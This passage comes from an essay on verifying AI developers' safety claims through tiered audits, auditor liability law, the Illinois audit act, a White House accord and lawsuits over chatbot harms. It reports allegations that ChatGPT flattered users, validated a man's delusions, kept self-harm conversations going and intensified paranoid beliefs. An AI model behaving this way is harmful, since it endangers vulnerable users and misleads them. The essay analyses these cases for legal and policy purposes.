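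AAL-3 removes the need for most of that trust. Several auditors follow the company for years, review major decisions as they happen, and track its computing closely enough to say that it has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They could detect most concealment, as long as the monitoring equipment works and at least one of them is honest and competent.

At AAL-4, the auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. They check the hardware for tampering, inspect sites without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues took this level from arms control and suggest that audits of this kind might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. An entirely new method of evasion could still defeat the checks.

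They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be possible in 2027 only after heavy investment. The first audits a hospital is likely to see will therefore depend partly on the developer's honesty, which many readers would most like an auditor to check.

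An audit's conclusion can also become outdated within days or weeks, as developers change their models and filters. Under the proposal, each finding would come with a list of the conditions it depends on and would lapse when one of them changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

### What financial auditors mean by assurance

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. A company's directors prepare its accounts, and an outside accountant examines the evidence and gives an opinion on them. International auditing standards require the accountant to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence, meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. An auditor checking a bank balance would rather hear from the bank than read the company's own spreadsheet. Similarly, rerunning a safety test gives an AI auditor better evidence than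 reading the developer's slides about it. Quantity doesn't make up for irrelevance, so ten thousand short conversations would be weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in long ones.

An accountant who has enough evidence for high, though not absolute, confidence gives reasonable assurance and states the conclusion positively: "in our opinion the statements are fair." A review is a cheaper engagement that consists mostly of questioning managers and checking whether the figures look plausible. It gives limited assurance, and the reviewer states the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the statements are wrong. That can be true because the accounts are sound or because the reviewer checked too little to find a problem, so a reader has to know what work the reviewer did.

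The sample conclusion for AAL-1 has this negative form. AAL-2 falls short of reasonable assurance because its auditor assumes there is no active deception, whereas a financial audit aims to detect material misstatements from fraud as well as error, even though some well-hidden fraud will escape it. AAL-3 is closer to reasonable assurance.

Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to judge accounts against, an advantage that no assurance level can supply. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing criteria with enough detail. An auditor can already give an opinion on whether a developer followed its own framework. An opinion that the model is safe would be much bolder, because the auditor would have to supply most of the standard as well as the finding. The auditor would also have to show that the underlying tests are reliable enough to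 support that opinion.

A company may also refuse to hand over evidence. Under the international standard, a financial auditor must then qualify its opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues cite this standard to support drawing "adverse inferences" when a developer refuses access without good reason. The standard does not go that far. An auditor needs evidence that a company's accounts are wrong to give an adverse opinion, and a missing document is not such evidence by itself. For a hospital, either response would be far better than a clean report that left out the refusal.

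### Who may legally rely on an auditor's report

A hospital that trusts an audit report may still have no claim against the auditor if the report is wrong. Suppose the auditor reports that the chatbot's safeguards against dangerous dosing advice held up in testing, and the hospital spends $2 million installing the chatbot. The hospital then learns that the auditor carelessly left a batch of failed tests out of its count, and it has to scrap the system. Its contract with the developer caps what it can recover from the developer, so it seeks the rest of its loss from the auditor. But the auditor's contract was with the developer, so the hospital must show that the auditor owed it a duty of care even without a contract between them.

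The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet, which showed a net worth of more than $1 million. The company was in fact insolvent, and its books listed about $700,000 in customer debts that did not exist. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. They knew Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, but they didn't know which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and lost the money when Stern went bankrupt.

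A jury found the accountants negligent and awarded about $187,000, but the Court of Appeals threw out the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip would otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case in which a seller had hired public weighers to certify a shipment of beans for a particular buyer. The weighers owed that buyer a duty because the buyer's use of the certificate was the purpose of the weighing. The court let Ultramares retry its fraud claim, however, and held that accountants who certify something as true to their own knowledge, when they have no such knowledge, may be liable to strangers who rely on it.

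On these principles, the hospital probably loses its negligence claim. New York's court restated the test in 1985 in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen*. The auditor must have known that its report would serve a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it for that purpose, and must have done something that linked it to that party. The hospital might meet this test if the auditor had sent it the report and answered its questions about dosing before the purchase. If the hospital had only downloaded the report, it would have to prove fraud, for example by showing that the auditor described tests it never ran.

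Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under this section, a professional who carelessly supplies false information is liable to a "limited group of persons" whom the professional intends to guide, or knows that the client intends to guide. The loss must come from justifiable reliance on the information in the transaction it was meant to influence, or in a substantially similar one. The auditor need not know the group's members by name. If the developer told the auditor that the report was for hospitals considering the chatbot, our hospital has a good claim. If the auditor knew only that all sorts of customers read such reports, the hospital's claim probably fails. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an accountant is not liable when the accountant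 knows that lenders and investors customarily use audited accounts but not that this client has any particular use in mind.

Because of the words "justifiable reliance", a clearly stated assurance level protects the auditor legally as well as helping careful readers. If the auditor states prominently in the report that it gives limited assurance, after three weeks of testing in English, a hospital will find it hard to complain about failures in Spanish.

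In England the leading case is *Caparo v. Dickman*, which the House of Lords decided in 1990. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical equipment company, and then took it over. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The Lords had to assume for the appeal that these allegations were true, but they held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but this was not enough to create a duty. Parliament required audits so that shareholders as a body could supervise the company's managers, and Caparo had used this one to decide whether to buy shares. The auditors owed it no duty even for the shares it bought when it was already a shareholder.

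Under *Caparo*, the hospital's case would depend partly on the purpose of the audit. If the developer commissioned the report to check its compliance with a safety law, an English court could well find that the auditor took no responsibility for anyone's purchasing decision. The hospital would have a stronger case if the report was written for prospective health-care customers and the auditor knew that they would very likely rely on it when deciding whether to buy. Even then, the auditor could try to exclude liability by stating in the report who was entitled to rely on it.

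These cases all concern financial loss, and a patient who is physically injured may have a stronger claim than the hospital. Under section 311 of the *Restatement*, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm to third persons whom they should expect it to endanger. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. An auditor of medical chatbots could face a similar claim, though no court has yet had to decide how far a software auditor resembles an aircraft inspector.

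The hospital can settle the matter before buying by asking the auditor to agree in writing that the hospital may rely on the report, as lenders sometimes ask surveyors to do. The auditor may charge for this and cap its liability.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit could also help the developer by serving as evidence in court that it took reasonable care. The procedural safeguards they describe, such as a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, also protect the developer. An injured patient, however, would see only the finished report, much as the Mantovanellis did.

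### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has gone further than other states in making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law largely follows those of California and New York but adds an annual independent audit. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a commitment in the developer's own words rather than a duty to undergo an audit.

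The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines compliance with section 10 of the act, which largely repeats California's publication duties and its ban on false statements. To do this properly, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public statements with its records. This would supply some of the verification that California removed from SB 53.

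The auditor does not have to decide whether any model is safe, so a developer that sets loose limits in its framework and keeps to them could get a clean report. The hospital would also learn nothing about dosing, because the act, like California's, covers only catastrophic risk.

Under the act, the auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying, which could make a long technical audit slow and its conclusions hard for anyone else to check. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor that spent a month reading documents and one that spent half the year testing the developer's controls could therefore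 both report that the developer had "substantially complied".

The report must list any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor attest that the public summary is fair. Illinois doesn't require this, though a misleading summary could violate the act's ban on false statements.

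The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, and the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests. The legislature evidently expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

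A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's act, and again only the Attorney General can sue for them. The act requiring the audit sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. But it doesn't change existing legal remedies, so the hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the auditor.

That claim might draw on a less familiar part of section 552. Someone under a "public duty" to give information is liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to benefit, with no need to show that the information was for a limited group. The hospital's lawyer could argue that an auditor reporting under the Illinois act has such a duty. But the act aims to prevent catastrophes, so a court would probably say that it protects people who might die in one, and a hospital that wasted $2 million on software is not obviously in that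 class.

### The White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner than Illinois requires. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this and receive the reports. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.

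The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

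These promises are weaker than the word "auditor" suggests. As *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports, they are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor is also due to be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so it may at first have little to audit against. Its reports go to a committee of the company's own board, which helps directors but gives a hospital nothing to rely on. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could still be liable under ordinary consumer law for making a false claim about its product.

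The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, takes a narrower position than Brundage and colleagues. It accepts that outside assessment can help manage severe risks where appropriate, but not that every safety claim needs it. There are decent reasons for this, since few outsiders know as much about a new model as the people who built it, each extra person with access to dangerous findings could leak them, and a minor update may not need a new examination. But the developer usually decides what is appropriate, and it may be least inclined to invite outsiders in when its own results are worrying or its release date is close, which is when outsiders would most want an examination. By signing the accord, three of the Forum's founders have now accepted an external auditor without that qualification.

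### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

The most serious objection to audits is that the developer normally selects and pays the auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract and may put off other developers. Even without a bribe, that risk can affect how hard an auditor pushes for a missing document, or whether it calls a problem "material".

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that the problem is real. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other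 people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. It may also understate how hard it is to audit AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney a week later and get a comparable number, while two competent AI auditors may disagree about what to measure. Still, the results give good reason to worry about developers picking their own auditors.

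The Illinois act addresses the crudest conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, a ban on results-based fees does not remove the auditor's hope of being hired again. The ban on financial interests probably doesn't remove it either, since the act expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit. The act doesn't limit how long one auditor may serve the same developer, or stop an auditor from also selling it advice. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

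Brundage and colleagues would separate auditing from consulting, bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the companies they audit, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. They also want audit firms not to depend heavily on any one client. Other fields often see a risk when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, but it would be hard to stay below that threshold in an industry this small. An auditor that earned equal fees from the six companies in the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get nearly 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

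They also propose an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. This looks more promising than further rules about shareholdings, because repeat inspections would make auditors worry about more than displeasing a client. The body would need a law to give it authority, and it would compete with developers and auditors for a small pool of experts.

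The more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Brundage and colleagues preferred payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the audited company, and wanted progress towards them by the end of 2026. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act. A legislature could use the same method to fund audits and let a public agency assign the auditors, much as in Gujarat. The agency might choose badly, and developers would be more reluctant to open their files to an auditor they had not picked. The agency could reduce both problems by assigning auditors from an accredited list and letting a developer object to a particular one for good reason.

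Wider liability would also give auditors a reason to resist their clients, since an auditor that owes nothing to hospitals has little to lose by failing them. But Cardozo's worry applies here. An auditor that earned $500,000 from an AAL-1 engagement could not pay twenty hospitals that had each lost $2 million, and few small organisations would accept the work on those terms. If damages were capped at some multiple of the fee and backed by compulsory insurance, the hospitals would recover only part of their losses, but both the auditor and its insurer would have a reason to check the count of failed tests.

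## The third view: courts, where the other side can question the evidence

People who see the courts as the main check on developers think it is useful that an injured user's lawyer has a reason to hope the developer is wrong. An auditor, even one assigned by a public agency, has no particular reason to hope so. In this view, a safety assessment is only a company's account of itself until an opponent can obtain the records behind it, question its authors and call rival experts to challenge its methods.

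A US civil lawsuit gives an opponent those powers. In discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial, which is more than most European courts allow. At trial, each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses in front of the jury. John Henry Wigmore, a leading American scholar of evidence in the early twentieth century, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though skilled questioning can also make an honest scientist look dishonest. Unlike someone who only reads a system card, a lawyer can ask its authors why they stopped at 1,000 test conversations and confront them with any email in which a colleague asked for more.

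### The argument for liability

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that courts can be better than regulators at getting information about dangerous products from their manufacturers. A regulator has a limited budget and often depends on what manufacturers choose to send it. A lawyer who earns a share of the damages has good reason to keep requesting documents that the manufacturer hasn't handed over.

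In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers who must pay for the harm they cause will look for precautions that no legislator would think to require. He would make developers of unpredictable and hard-to-control systems strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Because no company could pay for a true catastrophe, he would also let juries award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could plausibly have caused far more harm.

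A 2025 ruling let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide go forward. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents many injured families, hoped the ruling would "force Silicon Valley to pump the brakes".

Weil's proposal would make safety assessments less important in court, because a strictly liable developer owes damages no matter how well it tested. The developer's insurer might read the assessment more closely than the court would. An assessment matters far more in a negligence suit, where the jury has to decide what the developer knew and whether it took reasonable care.

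### Quoting the system card against the developer

Suppose the user who followed the chatbot's dosing advice sues for negligence in a US federal court. Her lawyer wants to show the jury page forty of the system card, which reports that the model gave dangerous dosing advice in 3 of 1,000 long test conversations. The other side could object that the page is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the jury cannot watch the person who made the statement answer questions about it.

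Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement does not count as hearsay when its opponent offers it, because a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The statement need not have been damaging when the company made it, and its author need not have had first-hand knowledge.

The rule also covers what employees say about matters within the scope of their jobs while they still work for the developer. If a safety researcher wrote to a colleague that "we haven't tested long chats nearly enough", the user can offer that message against the developer, even if every manager disagreed with it. The user could not use this rule for an interview the researcher gave after resigning, but could call the researcher as a witness. An outside laboratory's report is a harder case. The rule covers it if the developer adopted the findings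 as its own, which it arguably did if it printed them in the system card without reservation.

Even after page forty is admitted, the developer can contradict its own card, or argue that results from long conversations are irrelevant because hers was short. Under Rule 106, when one side shows the jury part of a statement, the other can require any other part that the jury should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023, this has applied even to parts that would be hearsay. If the next paragraph explains that the testers had switched off the medical filter, the jury will hear that too. The developer would have a weaker argument for adding the sentence "With its safeguards in place, the model is safe for general release", because it does little to explain the dosing result.

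### When the developer offers its own report

The developer wants the jury to take that sentence as proof that the model was safe. Rule 801(d)(2) does not help, because the developer is quoting its own words rather than the user's. The sentence is hearsay, and the developer needs an exception.

The nearest hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), for business records. It covers a record made at or near the time of the events, from information supplied by someone who knew the facts, if the business kept it in the ordinary course and made such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source or the way the business prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

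The leading case on records made in anticipation of a lawsuit is the Supreme Court's decision in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A collision at a Massachusetts railway crossing on Christmas Day 1940 injured Hoffman and killed his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave his account to a railway manager and a state official. The engineer died before the trial, and the railway's trustees offered his signed statement as a business record, arguing that the railway regularly took such statements after accidents. The Court refused to admit it because a railway's business is running trains, and the "primary utility" of an accident statement was "in litigating, not in railroading". If regularly taking such statements were enough, any company could make its own version of events admissible by routinely recording it.

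On this reasoning, a judge could reasonably admit the log of the dosing tests and exclude the conclusion about general release. Staff recorded the results as they ran the tests, and engineers needed them to decide what to fix. The company wrote the conclusion for publication, perhaps after lawyers had edited the draft, and had an obvious motive to present things favorably. The developer could reply that it publishes a card with every model and that California now requires part of it from large developers. That is a respectable argument, but the railway also followed a routine.

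The developer can also call the researchers who ran the tests to tell the jury what they did and found. It can still offer the card for a purpose other than proving its contents true, such as showing that the developer published a warning or that its managers honestly believed the model was safe.

The hearsay rule does not apply to a chatbot's replies, because under the federal rules only a person can make a "statement". This can help either side. OpenAI said in its answer to the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents rely on other replies in the same conversations.

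The asymmetry between the two sides is therefore smaller than it first looks. A developer can usually get its evidence of safety before a jury, but it has to send witnesses who can answer questions about it, which is much of what supporters of litigation want.

### Experts and Rule 702

A developer can also use its tests in court through an expert. Under Rule 703, an expert may base an opinion on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. A computer scientist hired by the developer could study its unpublished results and testify that the safeguards worked, but she could not simply read the system card aloud. The developer may show the jury the inadmissible material behind her opinion only if its value in helping jurors judge that opinion substantially outweighs the risk that they will treat it as proof. The user's lawyer can question her about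 any of the material she relied on.

Under Rule 702, the judge decides whether the expert may give the opinion at all. Since it was amended in December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side calling the expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The drafters said this standard was not new. They amended the rule because many judges had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly, when the judges should have decided that first.

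If the developer's expert concludes from 1,000 conversations in English that the chatbot is safe for Spanish speakers, the judge should now ask whether the data support that conclusion before letting the jury hear it. The same rule applies to the injured user, and it may hurt her more because she has to prove that the chatbot's advice caused her injury, and her expert may have had only a few weeks with a model that the developer's staff studied for a year. It is also far from settled whether current AI tests are reliable enough to support such opinions.

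### Later fixes and lawyers' reviews

Suppose the developer adds a filter for dosing questions a month after the injury. Jurors might take this as an admission of fault. Rule 407 bars the user from citing the filter to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, so that a company can repair its product without damaging its defence. She may still cite it for another purpose, for example to show that a filter was feasible if the developer disputes that.

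The rule covers only measures that a company takes after the injury. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman who says ChatGPT drew him into weeks of delusion, began the conversations at issue in May 2025. The month before, OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. A rule like 407 would not keep evidence of that withdrawal out of his case.

Brooks sued in a California state court, where developers have less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that California's equivalent of Rule 407 does not apply to strict liability claims, whereas the federal rule has expressly covered product defects since 1997. If California courts decide that ChatGPT is a product, families could cite the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after Adam Raine's death as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

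Several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 limits the use of a fix as evidence, but not the use of the investigation that led to it. An internal review of what went wrong can be more useful to the user than evidence of the filter, so developers may try to keep such reviews secret by involving lawyers.

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. If the developer's general counsel asks the safety team whether the dosing results could expose the company to lawsuits, the team's answer is probably privileged, but the results themselves are not. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' communications with company lawyers but not the underlying facts. State privilege law applies when a federal court hears a claim under state law, but it generally makes a similar distinction.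 Copying a lawyer on a routine test report does not make the report privileged.

Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can still obtain factual material if it shows that it has a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get the equivalent, but it can almost never obtain a lawyer's own opinions. A review that the company would have carried out anyway isn't protected. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for the bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it gave the resulting report to about fifty employees and several regulators. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it.

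By that reasoning, an ordinary pre-release safety review is open to discovery, while an investigation that lawyers commission after a death may not be. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the developer. The more it insists that it prepared a review for litigation, the more that review resembles the engineer's statement in *Palmer*. A company that cites a privileged review as proof of its care will usually have to let the other side read it.

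### Safety rules as proof of what a company knew

A company's own safety rules can show that it foresaw a danger and thought preventing it was practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal police-car crash, California's Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. The jury does not have to treat a broken rule as negligence, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. If breaking a rule were automatically negligent, the developers with the strictest rules would face the greatest legal risk.

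The Raine family's lawyers use OpenAI's rules in this way. They allege that OpenAI's early guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company replaced this with an instruction to keep the conversation going. They argue that this change shows OpenAI understood the danger and chose to keep users engaged. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death and says that he misused the product.

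Brooks's lawsuit, which does not involve a death, uses a wider range of company material. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Brooks spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days and asked it more than 50 times for a reality check on a mathematical theory that it had told him was revolutionary. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". They argue that because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, OpenAI could also have made it stop dangerous conversations. They also quote a support agent who wrote to Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards".

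Some of this material is much stronger than the rest. The April admission is good evidence of what OpenAI knew because it came before Brooks's crisis. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's figure that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. But OpenAI published that figure in October 2025, so it does not show what the company knew in May.

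Another of their figures comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations. They flagged 83 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for "over-validation". To judge how damaging that figure is, a jury would need to know how often the same tool flags ordinary conversations, and Adler would probably have to testify and explain his method.

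Internal warnings can also show that a developer knew about a particular user. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that seven lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the authorities about the shooter's account, which had been flagged internally for "gun violence activity and planning". Later lawsuits allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the families can prove that the recommendation was overridden, they will have evidence that OpenAI chose not to report the account, which is worse for the company than evidence of an oversight.

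### The suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits that November, four of them over suicides. All seven alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge then brought together 13 California cases to handle their shared discovery and legal questions. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026. The attorneys general of eight other states have separately sued OpenAI over its safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

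Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families answer that its makers designed it to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that this should be treated like any other product defect.

The answer would affect who has the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a Californian who shows that a product's design caused an injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If that rule applied, OpenAI would need admissible evidence to prove this about its own design, and its published conclusions might not qualify.

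The families' negligence claims do not depend on the answer. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though courts were still divided over whether such platforms are products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. OpenAI has other defences to negligence. In a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

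The main federal ruling so far concerns a murder-suicide. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court later that month.

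OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the second case because the state case covered the same events. It also accused the estates of shopping for a favourable court and trying to recover damages twice, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Whether ChatGPT encouraged violence in a way that caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. He added that the failure-to-warn claim depends on "defendants' knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk" (constructive knowledge is what a company should have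 known), and that OpenAI may have known different things about the two risks.

The ruling is procedural and does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. It means a federal court may examine what OpenAI knew about its model while a state court examines largely the same records under California's rules.

### Delay, private settlements and careful emails

Courts are slow and usually act after someone has been hurt. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the California litigation could last for years. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any jury that hears these cases will be judging a model that is no longer available in ChatGPT.

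A court can sometimes move faster. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge kept his account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over his chat logs. She could name the person, the account and the danger, but nobody can describe a catastrophe from an unreleased model so precisely, and a judge would rarely halt a release on a general fear. The threat of damages may still make developers more careful, but it works badly for harms that no company could afford to compensate. Weil's punitive damages are meant to address this problem, and they would require courts to estimate the cost of disasters that did not happen.

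Lawsuits can also end in private settlements. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case that had given Tech Justice Law Project hope, along with several others, without disclosing the terms. Grieving parents have every right to settle, but the public then gets no verdict, and court orders may keep the documents produced in discovery secret. OpenAI would find it harder to end its litigation this way, because it would have to satisfy dozens of families and the state attorneys general have reasons beyond money to want a public result. Still, a developer can pay the most to settle the cases with the worst documents, so the cases that reach a jury may make its conduct look better than it was.

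The objection about candour is the most awkward for this view, because companies have more reason to avoid creating frank records when lawsuits are good at extracting them. The support agent who wrote to Brooks about "a critical failure" was honest with a distressed customer, and Brooks's lawyers quoted the sentence in a complaint. A cynical company might respond to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits by searching less for dangerous accounts.

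The law already discourages that sort of ignorance, since a developer can be liable for risks it should have known about. Developers also need good records to defend themselves and to fix problems. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), when an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The court refused to recognise a privilege for routine safety reviews because it thought companies had enough other reasons to carry them out.

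That argument is probably right about whether developers will run tests, but it is less convincing about how frankly their staff will write about the results. A 2005 US federal law set a compromise for hospitals that might also work for AI developers. The analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations are privileged, but patients can still obtain their own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a team's frank discussion of why a safeguard failed, while leaving the test logs and the user's conversations open to discovery.

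## The fourth view: regulators that can demand evidence and shift the burden of proof

An injured user may get the developer's test logs through discovery and find that nobody ran the relevant test. If she has to prove that the safeguards failed in long conversations in Spanish, and the developer never tested any, the missing evidence counts against her. Supporters of a fourth view would put the burden of proof on the developer, because it has the model, the logs and the staff who understand both, and can usually settle a disputed fact more easily than anyone else. The developer would also have a reason to run the test if it expected to lose whenever such a fact stayed uncertain.

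Other industries already put the burden of proof on companies. American drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it, and the EU's chemicals regulation has an article headed "No data, no market". Drug companies do this by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks for particular patients at a particular dose. No developer can prove a chatbot safe in every conversation, so a similar burden on AI developers would have to apply to similarly narrow claims, and the regulator would have to be able to judge the evidence for them.

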